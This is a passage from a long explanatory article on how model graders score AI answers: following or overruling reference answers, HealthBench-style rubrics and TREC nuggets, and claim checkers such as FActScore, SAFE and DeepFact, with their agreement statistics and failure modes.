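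The errors that remain in the better graders are also of a different kind. With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-5 wrongly rejected only 1.2% of the candidates that matched the swapped reference, but it accepted 8.2% of the true candidates that did not match it. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B accepted about a quarter of these true candidates. Accepting them is an error only if a grader should follow a wrong reference, which is open to dispute.

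### Obeying or overruling the reference

Lee and colleagues think the grader should compare the candidate with the reference it has been given, even if the grader would have answered differently. Facts change over time and differ between places, so a reference that looks wrong may be newer or local. Some datasets also contain counterfactual answers on purpose, to test whether a system uses the documents it is given.

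Following the references also keeps the score well defined. Two graders that follow the same references should give nearly the same result, and a new version of the grader should not change it. If someone finds a wrong reference, they can correct it and regrade the affected answers. If a grader sometimes overrides the references, nobody can tell from the score which ones it applied.

The argument for letting a grader overrule the reference is that people usually want to know whether a system's answers are true. Feng and colleagues point out that graders given only references inherit the gaps in them. In a milder case, the fire-safety grader that Chae and colleagues tested marked down answers for being more specific than the official reply. A grader that always followed the reference would also have failed all twelve models on the question about imports and GDP.

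Overruling references improves the verdicts only if the references are wrong more often than the grader. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 references are wrong and that the grader would answer 90% of the questions correctly. If it overruled every reference it disagreed with, it would correct about 18 of the 20 wrong references but replace 98 of the 980 right ones with wrong answers. If instead 5% of the references were wrong and the grader were right 99% of the time, it would correct about 50 and spoil about 10. Overruling may therefore work on easy questions whose references contain many mistakes. It is a bad idea on obscure questions such as those in SimpleQA, where references exist because models don't know the answers.

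Models can also be confidently out of date. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models, without documents, on 59 questions whose answers had changed when an official body corrected a published text. When the models committed to one version, it was the uncorrected one 45% of the time. For example, all five said that a certain test of plastics for food contact is not mandatory under EU rules, which matches the first published text but not the corrected one. A grader with the same outdated knowledge would overrule a correct reference and favour systems that had learned the same text, which would bring back the kind of shared error behind self-preference.

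Agreement among several models is better evidence than one model's opinion, but how much better depends on the models and the questions. In Yue and Vance's study, the models' shared answer was nearly always right. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), when eight model-generated candidates agreed on a medical question, their answer was wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three ordinary test sets and 79% of the time on a very hard one. The answer key may have been wrong in some of those cases, but probably not in most. Models often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both got a question about an image wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% by chance.

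### Flagging the conflict for a person

A grader can follow the reference in its verdict and report separately that it would have answered the question differently. A person then checks the reference. This keeps the score reproducible and limits the work, because each reference needs checking only once, however many systems are tested. In Yue and Vance's study, people had to examine only 69 of 5,406 questions.

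Epoch AI, a research group, has used this approach on FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The group said it would wait for a thorough human review before changing the scores. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

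Most of the problems that models flag may be false alarms. For *VADE* (2026), a set of professional tasks for AI agents, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed 50 finance tasks that experts had also checked. Both models found all five problems the experts had found, but Claude flagged 14 tasks and GPT flagged 12, so more than half of each model's flags were unconfirmed. The researchers recommend the models as a first screen, not as a replacement for expert review. Reading 14 tasks instead of 50 would still save experts most of the work.

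Disagreement between graders is another useful trigger. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 statements that an automated checker had accepted. Of the statements a second model had disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of those chosen at random. The first figure represents only three errors, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

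Models can also do some of the sorting before a person looks. In *Unanimously Wrong*, telling the models to argue against their shared answer changed none of 746 answers. Giving them retrieved evidence against it changed 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. A flag therefore deserves somewhat more attention if the models keep their answer after a search for contrary evidence than if they answered from memory alone.

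The person who checks a flag can also be biased. Krumdick and colleagues advised their annotators to lean towards trusting the references, which was sensible because experts had already verified them. But someone looking for wrong references should not know which answer is the reference, a precaution Kamalloo and colleagues took in 2023.

Flagging still misses many errors. MMLU's earlier expert review had corrected 85 of the keys in Yue and Vance's comparison, and according to EconoTimes, the twelve models unanimously disagreed with the original key in only 34 of those cases. Requiring unanimity would have missed the other 51. A lower threshold, such as eight models out of twelve, would catch more of them but raise more false alarms, and no threshold will catch a wrong reference that matches the models' own answers.

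## Grading long answers against checklists

Most of the answers so far have been a few words long. People also ask AI systems questions that take several paragraphs to answer, and a single reference answer is a poor guide to those. Suppose the question is how *Frankenstein* came about, and the reference answer is "Mary Shelley began it in 1816 for a ghost story contest that Lord Byron proposed". A system replies:

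In the summer of 1816, bad weather kept Mary Shelley and her friends indoors by Lake Geneva. Lord Byron proposed that they each write a ghost story, and hers became *Frankenstein*. She finished the novel in 1817 and dedicated it to Byron. It was published in London on 1 January 1818, with her name on the title page, and a second edition followed in 1823.

The first paragraph contains everything in the reference. The other two each contain a false statement. The first edition actually named no author, and Shelley dedicated it to her father, William Godwin. The reference doesn't mention the title page or the dedication, so neither statement contradicts it, and a grader that only compares the answer with the reference should accept the answer. A grader told to reject false additions would have to rely on its own knowledge, as it would without a reference.

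Matching can also give a good answer a low score. Another system might explain that Shelley had heard discussions about electricity and the origin of life, and that the story came to her in a waking dream. That answer is reasonable, but it shares almost nothing with the reference.

### What experts look for in a long answer

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to choose the better of two long answers and explain why. Experts in the same field often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that allows more than two graders, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history.

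Xu and colleagues attribute this to differences in what the experts valued, not to careless grading. Factual accuracy came up 36 times in 50 of the experts' explanations and 20 times in 50 explanations by non-experts from an earlier study. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and 6 times for non-experts. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both groups.

ROUGE, a score based on words shared with a reference, picked the experts' preferred answer 58% of the time. Always picking the longer answer did better, at 68%. Model graders also had trouble with overall preference. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues found in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) that a model agreed with dietitians on 68% of choices and with psychologists on 64%, where chance would give 50%. But people may not agree with each other much more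 often. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts agreed on their overall preference among research reports only 55% of the time.

Xu and colleagues recommended judging qualities such as accuracy and completeness separately. Checklists go further by splitting a good answer into many small items that a grader can mark individually.

### Nuggets

A nugget is one fact that a good answer should contain. The method dates from 2003 and comes from TREC, a series of contests for search and question answering systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated it for the 2024 contest, in which systems wrote answers of up to 400 words based on a large collection of web passages. The automated version has four steps:

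1. GPT-4o reads the passages that are relevant to the question and builds a list of up to 30 facts, each no longer than 12 words.
2. It labels each fact "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential. A program keeps the 20 most important.
3. For each candidate answer, GPT-4o decides whether the answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The wording does not have to match.
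4. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully contains.

One question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade in slaves and goods across the Atlantic. These are five of its nuggets, shortened, with GPT-4o's verdicts on one answer:

| Nugget | Label | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured people and sold them to Europeans | vital | fully |
| They waged wars to capture more | vital | no |
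| They traded slaves for firearms | vital | partly |
| The trade's scale depended on them | vital | fully |
| Slavery within Africa increased | okay | partly |

A partial match earns nothing under the strict rule. If these five nuggets were the whole list, the answer would score 50% on vital nuggets (2 of 4) and 40% on all nuggets (2 of 5). Adding ten false statements to the answer would not change these scores, because the method only counts how many of the listed facts appear.

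To test the automatic scores, NIST assessors edited GPT-4o's draft nuggets for 36 questions and wrote their own for another 20, then marked the answers of 45 systems by hand. The automatic ranking of systems overall had a Kendall's tau of 0.887 with the human ranking based on edited nuggets and 0.727 with the one based on the assessors' own nuggets. If we ignore ties, about 6% and 14% of pairs of systems were in the wrong order, respectively. On single questions, tau averaged only 0.36 to 0.54, which corresponds to 32% to 23% of pairs in the wrong order.

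One would expect this difference with short lists. The edited lists had about nine vital nuggets each, so one changed verdict moves a system's score on that question by about 11 points, but its average over 36 questions by only 0.3. Pradeep and colleagues therefore consider the automatic method a good substitute when comparing systems but inadequate for examining individual answers.

Agreement on single questions rose from a tau of 0.49 to 0.66 when people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o only checked the answers for them. Part of the disagreement had therefore been about which facts belonged on the list. GPT-4o was also stricter than the assessors, marking 27.2% of the edited nuggets as fully present where they marked 35.6%. Both marked the same 23.8%, which gives a kappa of about 0.65. Only one assessor marked each question, so there is no kappa between human assessors to compare this with.

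### HealthBench

Nuggets cover facts, while a rubric can also list advice and questions that an answer should include and mistakes it should avoid. One of the best-known rubric tests is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries contributed to HealthBench.

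Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The score is

score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 7, 5, 3 and −8 points. An answer that meets the first two scores 12 ÷ 15 = 80%. If it also makes the mistake described in the last criterion, it scores (12 − 8) ÷ 15 = 27%.

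Criteria that deduct points find real errors. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to assess the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. About 30% of the criteria for their questions described something to avoid. Where a rubric listed a specific inaccurate or harmful statement, 22.2% of the summaries contained it.

The standard grader is GPT-4.1, which judges one criterion at a time as met or not met. Studies of rubrics often report its agreement with physicians as macro-F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also uses. The formula resembles token F1, with verdicts in place of words:

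F1 for "met" = 2 × criteria both mark as met ÷ (criteria the grader marks as met + criteria people mark as met)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A grader that marked every criterion as met would therefore score 0 on the "not met" half. If the grader and people mark the same share of criteria as met, macro-F1 equals (1 + kappa) ÷ 2, so chance agreement (kappa = 0) gives 0.5.

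Agnoli and colleagues rechecked 3,000 of HealthBench's physician-graded examples. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other, with a macro-F1 of 0.707 compared with 0.681. Both levels of agreement are low. They correspond to kappas of roughly 0.41 and 0.36, far below those of people comparing short answers with references.

### Agreement on single criteria

Two later benchmarks also report how often people agree with each other on single criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. For *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three experienced analysts marked 4,052 criteria for financial reports.

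| Task | Measure | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Health questions adapted for Japan | macro-F1 | 0.76 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Financial reports | kappa | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The Japanese result overstates how well the models did relative to physicians. Two physicians marked each criterion independently, and a group that included physicians then settled their disagreements. Hisada and colleagues compared the models with the settled verdicts, but compared the physicians only with each other. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria. If each physician differed from the settled verdicts independently and equally often, each would have matched about 86% of those verdicts. The best grader, Qwen3.8-27B, matched about 85%, so it was probably about as good as one physician.

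Models do not always reach the human level, as the Brazilian exam answers in *BLUEX v2* showed. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models as graders of long research reports. Their macro-F1 with human annotators was 0.72 to 0.76, which Sharma and colleagues put at least 12 points below the best human agreement. The models' score fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 when graders could also answer "partially satisfied". Some of that drop occurs because a third label creates more ways to disagree, but GPT-4o also overused the partial label in the TREC study.

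The wording of a criterion also affects how consistently models grade it. In *Autorubric* (2026), model graders disagreed with each other on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but on about 14% to 15% of those that called for lists or depth. Splitting a rubric into smaller items does not always help. In *DEER* (2025), splitting lowered the correlation with expert ratings of 45 reports, and the correlation recovered only when experts added guidance on how to apply the items.

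Total scores can still follow expert opinion fairly well. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compared its scores for 72 research reports with independent expert assessments and found an average Kendall's tau of about 0.70 to 0.75.

### Who writes and checks the criteria

Writing rubrics by hand is slow. Sharma and colleagues' project took more than 2,800 hours of human work for 101 tasks, and people wrote and reviewed all 2,593 criteria. When a model expanded the finished criteria with qualifiers and examples, agreement with people fell by about 20 points, in one case from 0.76 to 0.56. If the human verdicts were based on the original criteria, as seems likely, the expansion had changed the criteria's meaning. Short examples written by people raised agreement by one to three points.

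Hisada and colleagues had more success with model drafts. GPT-5.5 adapted each criterion to Japanese medicine, and a specialist then accepted the draft, kept a plain translation or rewrote the criterion. The specialists accepted 80.7% of the drafts and rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria. Two other physicians approved 93.6% of the resulting criteria without changes. However, GPT-5.5 started from rubrics that physicians had written, and its prompt prohibited adding, deleting, merging or splitting criteria or changing their points. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can decide what a good answer should contain.

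Asking people to approve a model's work is also a weak check, because they tend to accept a plausible draft. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) had five people review a model's verdicts along with its reasoning, and they called 97.5% of the verdicts reasonable. That is far above the agreement in studies where people mark the criteria themselves. At TREC, assessors took about an hour per question to edit GPT-4o's nuggets and two and a half hours to write their own. The automatic ranking agreed more closely with the edited lists than with the handwritten ones, and the smaller number of questions with handwritten nuggets explains only part of that difference. The assessors who edited drafts may also have accepted some of the model's ideas about what mattered.

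Criteria written by experts contain mistakes too. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected came from the original HealthBench. One criterion deducted 8 points for correct first aid, and one rubric both rewarded and penalised stopping the same medication. Other criteria are right in one country and wrong in another. A rubric for a Brazilian conversation about chest pain required the answer to give Brazilian emergency numbers. After translation into Japanese, none of 54 answers met that criterion. When the physicians changed the numbers to 119, Japan's emergency number, 48 of the answers met it.

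### Errors that no criterion names

Even a correct rubric misses most errors that its writers did not foresee. Farrow and colleagues took answers by OpenAI's o3 to HealthBench questions, had another model plant one medical error in each without using the rubric, and graded both versions. The version with the error scored the same in 57.7% of pairs, lower in 31.1% and higher in 11.2%. Inconsistent grading presumably explains most of the higher scores and must also have caused some of the lower ones, so the rubrics probably caught fewer than 31% of the errors.

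Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors, and in 80.3% of their judgments, the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Two other medical benchmarks did worse than HealthBench, with the score staying the same in 76.6% of pairs on LiveMedBench and 89.2% on HealthBench Professional. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, while HealthBench has eleven.

How often the HealthBench score fell depended on the kind of error:

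| Planted error | Score fell |
|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 72.8% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 15.8% |

A physician writing a rubric can foresee that an answer might fail to send someone with chest pain to hospital, but cannot list every wrong dose it might give. A checklist measures how much of the expected content an answer covers, and it detects only the errors listed in its criteria. This favours long answers, because each extra paragraph may satisfy another criterion, while a false statement usually doesn't lower the score. Sharma and colleagues found a modest correlation between length and score for two of their three systems, though the longer reports may also have been more informative.

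A rubric can include broader criteria, such as one that deducts points for invented evidence. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each kind of planted error, the grader caught 90.6% of the cases of invented evidence. But it also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. With a broad criterion, the verdict again depends on what the grader knows.

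In the *Frankenstein* example, a criterion that deducted points for saying the first edition carried Shelley's name would catch one of the two errors. Someone would have to think of another criterion to catch the error about the dedication. The alternative is to check every claim in the answer.

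## Finding unsupported claims in long answers

A claim checker splits an answer into statements and looks for evidence for each one, so it can catch errors that nobody foresaw. It doesn't need a reference answer or a checklist. However, it can't detect what the answer leaves out, which checklists do well.

### One answer through every step

Here is a shorter version of the *Frankenstein* answer, with an opinion added at the end:

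Mary Shelley finished *Frankenstein* in 1817 and dedicated it to Lord Byron. It came out in London on 1 January 1818, with her name on the title page, and a second edition followed in 1823.

A full check has six steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. A language model turns the text into six short statements, such as "She dedicated it to Byron" and "Her name was on the title page".
2. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. The second example becomes "Mary Shelley's name was on the title page of the first edition of *Frankenstein*". The words "first edition" matter, because the second edition did name her.
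3. Choose the claims that need checking. No evidence can settle whether the book is thrilling, so that claim drops out and five remain.
4. Find evidence. The checker searches a supplied document or the web. Suppose it finds a library's description of both editions and a biography of Shelley.
5. Decide whether the evidence supports each claim. The biography supports the date of completion, and the library's description supports the publication details and the second edition. The description contradicts the other two claims, since Shelley dedicated the book to William Godwin and the first edition named no author. If the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the verdict is "inconclusive", which most checkers count as unsupported.
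6. Combine the verdicts. Three of the five claims have support, so the answer scores 60%. A stricter rule would fail the whole answer.

Some checkers merge steps to save time. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes one, VeriFastScore, which uses a small trained model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly one pass.

### Two ways to score an answer

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined the simplest score:

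FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims

A system's score is the average over the questions it answered, so refusals don't count against it. The definition assumes that it is always clear whether a source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally and that the sources don't contradict each other. Min and colleagues therefore tested it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because these assumptions roughly hold there.

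FActScore favors cautious answers. "Mary Shelley finished *Frankenstein* in 1817" scores 100% because its one claim is true, although it says almost nothing about how the book came about. Longer answers also tend to score lower. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that about 94.5% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies had support at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. The rate fell mainly because the model ran out of facts it could state reliably.

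F1@K, which came with a later checker called SAFE, also asks whether the answer contains enough supported claims. If *S* is the number of supported claims, *C* the number of all claims and *K* the number a good answer should contain, then

P = S ÷ C

R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. With K set to 5, the two scores rank these four answers very differently:

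| Answer | Claims | Supported | FActScore | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cautious sentence | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.33 |
| Four true claims | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0.89 |
| The example above | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.60 |
| A padded answer | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.67 |

F1@K ranks the cautious sentence last, but it also ranks the padded answer, which has ten unsupported claims, above the example, which has two. It is therefore a poor choice where a single false statement could do harm.

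The choice of K affects scores too. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets K for each kind of question at the median number of claims in all the systems' answers, which ranged from 11 to 32. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5, while an earlier version averaged 56.0. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to the later version's shorter answers, which had about half as many sentences. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead sets K at the median number of supported claims. That target is lower, so the two papers' scores are not comparable, although both are called VeriScore.

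### The first automatic checkers

Min and colleagues began with human checkers, who cost about $4 per biography. The human checkers gave InstructGPT a FActScore of 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%. The researchers then tried several automatic checkers on the same biographies. For each system, at least one automatic checker came within two points of the human score. But the one that came closest for InstructGPT and ChatGPT scored Perplexity 9.9 points too low. The researchers needed the human scores to know which checker to trust for each system.

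In 2024, Google DeepMind's SAFE checked claims with Google searches instead of Wikipedia. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The DeepMind team examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. If SAFE and the crowd workers were right whenever they agreed, SAFE's accuracy would be 72 + 0.76 × 28, or about 93%, and the crowd workers' would be at most 79%. Any shared mistakes would lower both figures.

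The DeepMind team described this performance as "superhuman". The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that the word might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, not better than a professional fact checker. The objection is fair, because a comparison with crowd workers doesn't measure how SAFE would do against experts.

Song and colleagues also criticized SAFE and FActScore for trying to check everything, including opinions and trivialities such as "3.2 is a number". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could settle, and it uses the surrounding sentences to work out what each pronoun refers to. Annotators preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

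Zhao and colleagues later tested FActScore and SAFE on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access checked each claim, and their majority verdict was the standard. FActScore's checker matched that verdict on 70.0% of claims, SAFE on 84.5%, and Zhao and colleagues' own checker, BAFE, on 89.3%. BAFE looks at a Wikipedia page first and makes a single web search only if the page doesn't support the claim. SAFE makes five searches per claim by default, but many of its results were duplicates or short extracts without enough context.

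### Errors at each step

The same answer gets a different score if the checker splits it too finely. If the checker divides "It came out in London on 1 January 1818" into a place, a day and a year, the example has seven claims instead of five, and its score rises from 60% to 71%. *DecMetrics* (2025) makes the same general point and adds that splitting can change what a claim means. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, SAFE split a single remark about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place".

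Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also remove the part that most needs checking. One answer stated that a 1968 championship win had solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm that he won and that he had the reputation without finding any evidence that the win strengthened it.

A claim of sensible length still can't be checked if it's unclear what it refers to. FActScore's method can produce claims like "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", with no indication of which film. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected claims from 14 existing test sets and discarded about 42% because a model that saw only the claim judged it ambiguous or impossible to verify.

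Newer splitters seem to do much better, at least on simple material. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 could not be understood on their own, and the model had missed three other claims.

Some claims, such as "*All My Sons* has key themes", are too vague to check usefully, however carefully a model extracts them. Others, such as claims about long-term influence or a country's competitive position, may need evidence from dozens of documents.

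Missing evidence is a larger problem. In Song and colleagues' study, people compared 320 claims with search results and found support for 176. The results contradicted only nine of the other 144 and were inconclusive for nearly all the rest. A checker given only short search extracts therefore can't distinguish most invented claims from true ones that are hard to look up. In the *Frankenstein* example, the score would fall from 60% to 40% if the search missed the biography.

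FActScore's checker can reject correct claims when it looks only at the Wikipedia page of the person in question. For example, it rejected a correct claim about who directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty does not name the director, although the film's own page does. This probably explains much of the checker's low agreement with people in Zhao and colleagues' test, where people could use any page.

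Sources and human checkers can also be wrong. Min and colleagues examined 30 Perplexity claims that human checkers had marked as unsupported. One repeated a Wikipedia sentence saying that a film had won its director several awards, although a table elsewhere in Wikipedia listed only one. The checkers had marked three others as unsupported by mistake.

Finally, a grader may fill gaps in the evidence from memory. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check InstructGPT's claims without any Wikipedia text, it accepted so many that InstructGPT scored 82.1%, nearly double the 42.5% it got from human evaluation. With the text, the score was 47.6%. The same thing happened on short answers in *SAGE* (2025), where GPT-3.5 rated its own accuracy at 0.81 without a search and 0.64 with one.

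Memory is especially unreliable for facts that have changed. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught small open models invented facts and later replaced those facts with new versions. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked whether a given answer was correct, they tended to accept both the old one and the new one. A grader that works from memory also has to judge whether a given answer is correct, so it could pass two answers that contradict each other.

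### True claims without support

If the only permitted source for the *Frankenstein* answer is Walter Scott's 1818 review, the claim "A second edition followed in 1823" is true but unsupported, because the review was written five years before that edition. A grader checking for support should therefore reject the claim, even though a grader checking for truth should accept it.

Min and colleagues chose to score claims by whether a source supports them because people can then decide which source they trust, and because sources often conflict. But an unsupported claim may still be true, so a low score does not necessarily mean that many claims are false, especially when the source is narrow. Kamalloo and colleagues faced a similar uncertainty in 2023 about the 47 answers for which they could find no source.

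Clear instructions don't remove the disagreement, because every reader needs some background knowledge to understand a source. Seo and colleagues give the example of a news report and a claim that use different names, "United" and "Red Devils", for the same football club. A model that knows both names refer to Manchester United finds the claim supported, while a person who doesn't follow football may not. Seo and colleagues classed 159 claims as ambiguous. They attributed about 20% of these to this kind of missing knowledge, 38% to incomplete or indirect statements in the document, and 10% to uncertainty about how exact a number had to be.

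FACTS Grounding, a Google test, has a related difficulty. Its rules exempt claims that "do not require grounding", so graders must first decide which claims those are.

A small study from November 2026 asked about support and truth separately. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, tested a university assistant that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 rated its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2, once for groundedness, meaning support in the university's documents, and once for correctness. They left four blocked questions out of the groundedness ratings. These are the kappas, which give partial credit for near misses:

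| | People with each other | GPT-5.4 with people |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 0.87 | 0.400 |
| Correctness | 0.60 | 0.144 |

People agreed with each other more about support than about truth. GPT-5.4 also agreed with people more about support, but its agreement with them was much lower than their agreement with each other. The averages make agreement look excellent despite this gap, since GPT-5.4's mean groundedness rating was 1.667 and the human mean was 1.632.

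When Farinas and colleagues ran the same assistant with a less compressed version of its language model, kappa rose to 0.463 for correctness and fell slightly to 0.389 for groundedness. With so few questions, none of these values is precise. But human ratings of correctness were clearly higher for the less compressed version, while GPT-5.4's ratings rose much less, so a university that relied on the model's ratings would have underestimated how much correctness it lost by using the cheaper, more compressed version.

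### Checking against a supplied document

Checking claims is simpler when the source document is provided, because graders don't have to search for evidence and all use the same text. Each FACTS Grounding question comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and the answer must draw only on that document. An answer passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried seven prompts on each of three models to choose the graders for the leaderboard's first version. They compared the verdicts with human labels on 402 answers. For each model they kept the prompt with the highest macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported answers.

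GPT-4o accepted 98% of the unsupported answers with a prompt modelled on SimpleQA's, but 32% with the prompt that Jacovi and colleagues chose. The SimpleQA-style prompt still had the higher accuracy, 83.7% compared with 80.5%, because people had called about 87% of the answers supported and the grader accepted nearly everything. Choosing the prompt by accuracy would therefore have produced a grader that found almost no errors. Even with the prompts chosen for them, the other two graders, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, accepted 45% and 56% of the unsupported answers.

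The final score is the average of the three graders' pass rates, which limits the effect of any one model's preference for its own answers. A separate check fails evasive answers. For example, a system could say that the company "faced challenges in Q3" when asked why revenue fell that quarter. The document supports this answer, but the answer doesn't explain the decline.

The second version uses newer graders, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports how well they did on 320 answers. One can work out the error counts from its published rates:

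| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers accepted | 35 of 68 | 22 of 68 |
| Supported answers rejected | 42 of 252 | 69 of 252 |
| Pass rate (people: 78.8%) | 76.6% | 64.1% |
| Kappa with people | 0.31 | 0.32 |

These kappas are far below those for short answers, partly because of the strict rule, under which missing or inventing a single fault in a long answer reverses the whole verdict. Averaging the two pass rates doesn't help much here either, because both graders err in the same direction. The mean is 70.3%, more than eight points below the human figure. Gemini's pass rate alone would have been closer, although Gemini missed more than half of the unsupported answers.

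### Small trained checkers

Graders that judge one claim at a time do better. They are usually tested on LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of documents and claims with human labels. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model, was an early success among checkers trained for this task. Seo and colleagues compared it with eight general-purpose models on claims from LLM-AggreFact and three other datasets. MiniCheck initially ranked second, ahead of OpenAI's o1.

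Seo and colleagues then checked the labels. Models flagged the labels of 344 of the 1,749 claims as doubtful, and human reviewers found that 117 of these claims had wrong labels and 159 were ambiguous. After the corrections, MiniCheck ranked fifth of nine with a macro-F1 of 81.2, behind models including o1 (85.4) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (86.0). It did worst on claims that required several steps of reasoning. The corrections may favour the large models somewhat, because people reviewed only labels that at least one large model had disputed. The ranking excluded the models that had flagged the labels, but similar models that remained may share their mistakes.

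By late 2026, trained checkers had caught up. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) list published results on all 29,320 test claims in *GauntletScore*. The best model, with 27 billion parameters, has a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, and one with 9 billion reaches 77.8%. GauntletScore, a commercial system that combines two trained models with a general-purpose one, also scores 79.5%. On a sample of about 3,000 claims, the general-purpose model alone scored 79.6% and the combined system 80.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

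The combined system counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree on it. This rule mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Compared with the general-purpose model alone, the system wrongly rejected 2.7 percentage points fewer of the supported claims, but it also caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

An accuracy near 80% may be less useful than it sounds. The two trained models in GauntletScore each accept about 89% of supported claims and catch about 67% of unsupported ones. If 10 of every 100 claims are unsupported, such a model flags about 7 of them, along with about 10 supported claims. More than half of the flags would be false alarms, and a person who reviewed only the flagged claims would miss the other 3 unsupported ones.

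Part of the remaining error comes from the test's own labels. On ExpertQA, one of the 11 datasets, GauntletScore and the six best published systems all score between 59% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%. Seo and colleagues reviewed 100 of its claims and reduced the number labelled unsupported from 50 to 29.

### Checking against the open web

On the web, a checker also has to find the right evidence and judge whether to trust it. That is manageable for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, but much harder for the long research reports that AI systems now write from many sources. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 claims from 15 such reports, in fields including public health and environmental engineering.

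The older methods, SAFE and VeriScore, were less accurate than a checker that accepted every claim would have been. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, SAFE was right on 55.9% of the claims and VeriScore on 52.5%, while roughly 59% of the claims had support. SAFE recognised only 41% of the supported claims, because it tended to reject a claim when no short extract from the search results confirmed it.

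Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, uses the whole report as context, retrieves full documents, generates follow-up questions about each document and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. Its accuracy was 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. These figures may be too high, because experts had revised the test's labels after reading the checker's arguments. It also did well on older tests with independent labels, matching 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims. But it costs $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or more than $200 for a report with 200 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim, but also lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

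The table compares both kinds of checking. The measures differ, so only large gaps mean much.

| Evidence | Material | Checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied document | Single claims, 11 datasets | Best published systems | 79.5% balanced accuracy |
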